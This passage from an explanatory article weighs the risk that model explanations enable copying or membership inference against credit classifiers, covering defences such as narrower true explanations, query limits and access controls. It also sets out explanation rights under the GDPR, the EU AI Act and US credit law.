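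Small alterations to explanations do even less against copying. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack on image classifiers in which altering the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Choosing a less revealing explanation can help more. For a linear model with 100 features, an attacker needs about 100 answers instead of one if the counterfactuals minimise the sum of absolute changes. Withholding LIME's default bin edges achieves little, since an attacker with similar records can compute their own.

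### True reasons that reveal little

Zhong and colleagues protect rule-based models by giving explanations that are narrower than the rules themselves. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below £5,000. If it gives an applicant that rule as the reason, she learns the decision for everyone with such an income. The lender could instead say that her income is below £5,000 and her savings are below £1,000. This explanation is still true, because everyone who fits it is refused, but it covers fewer people.

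The method adds a limited number of conditions that the applicant meets, chosen so that as few past records as possible fit the full description. Software can usually solve this standard covering problem exactly in seconds. A faster step-by-step method rules out at least 63% as many records as the best choice would. If an earlier explanation also fits a new query, the lender reuses it, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query.

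The researchers tested the method against three attack strategies, including using each explanation to plan the next query. For example, an attacker can move one feature just past the limit stated in the explanation. The defence aims to slow such attackers down, but a patient one can still find out which conditions are unnecessary by breaking them one at a time.

An honest applicant can waste effort in the same way. She may raise her savings to £1,500, reapply and be refused again. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its rule in two, according to savings, without changing any decision, which would make the longer reason an actual rule of the model. That is logically correct, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

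### Controls around the service

An organisation can also restrict how people obtain explanations. The table shows which of the five routes described at the start each restriction works against.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | What helps | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| In reply to his own query | Explaining only real decisions, with a limit per verified person | Attacks that need few queries, or several people working together |
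| From the service's predictions | Returning labels instead of scores, and limiting all queries | Slower attacks that use labels |
| From someone else's report | Leaving out exact values, restricting access and deleting old reports | Misuse of reports that customers share |
| Through privileged access | Giving staff only the access they need, and logging its use | Misuse of that access |
| From a published summary of the model | Testing for leaks before publication | Unlimited study of the published copy |

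Query limits help most against attacks that need many queries. A limit of 20 a day would stop an attack that takes millions of queries, but not one that takes a single query. Attacks that need few queries, such as the one by Aïvodji and colleagues, can also look like ordinary use, so monitoring for unusual volume may miss them.

Explaining only real decisions is stricter, because the attacker can't invent inputs. Someone who wants to copy the bank's rule would have to submit real applications under their own name. But honest applicants also can't explore what would happen if they saved more or borrowed less.

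An organisation can also give different people different explanations. Developers may need raw gradients to find errors, while a customer usually needs a few reasons in words. Since a stolen report can reveal a person's record even when it omits her data, the organisation should store reports as carefully as the data itself. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting reports, limiting how long they are kept, and logging who reads them.

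Protecting one output can leave another exposed. MemGuard defends against membership inference by slightly altering a model's confidence scores, but it leaves explanations unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues report that the explanation-guided attack by Liu and others still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 against MemGuard, which they attribute to the unprotected explanations. The explanations may be only part of the reason, since the same attack was already strong on one dataset without them.

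### What withholding costs

Refusing to explain anything would close the first route but leave the others partly open, since attackers can derive explanations from predictions. Honest recipients would lose the most. An applicant who doesn't know that her savings were the problem may spend a year increasing her income instead. If the bank's file wrongly says that she missed a payment, she may never find out, because the bank didn't tell her that missed payments mattered.

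Withholding explanations also makes it harder for outsiders to check a classifier for discrimination. Without explanations they often need many more queries, so a query limit meant for attackers could make their audits impossible. An organisation can reduce this problem by giving approved auditors more access than the public, but the organisation then decides who may examine it.

### What the law requires

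Many organisations can't withhold explanations entirely. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment.

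The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The credit assessor had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that this was not an automatic reason to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. A company can still protect details of its model this way.

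Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have serious adverse effects and rely on listed high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so organisations need to check which dates now apply.

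The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation entitle a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Zhong and colleagues quote the head of the US consumer finance regulator, who said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not reduce this right.

According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists "savings" and "income" could therefore be enough. Such a notice reveals far less about the model than SHAP scores or a counterfactual would, but it also gives the applicant less to act on.

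However, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually used. A lender that adds an unnecessary savings condition to hide its income rule could break this requirement if savings played no part in the decision. A regulator may not accept the argument that the lender could have split the rule in two.

These duties apply to decisions made about real people. They do not require a bank to explain what it would decide about invented applicants, to return gradients, or to answer the same person thousands of times.
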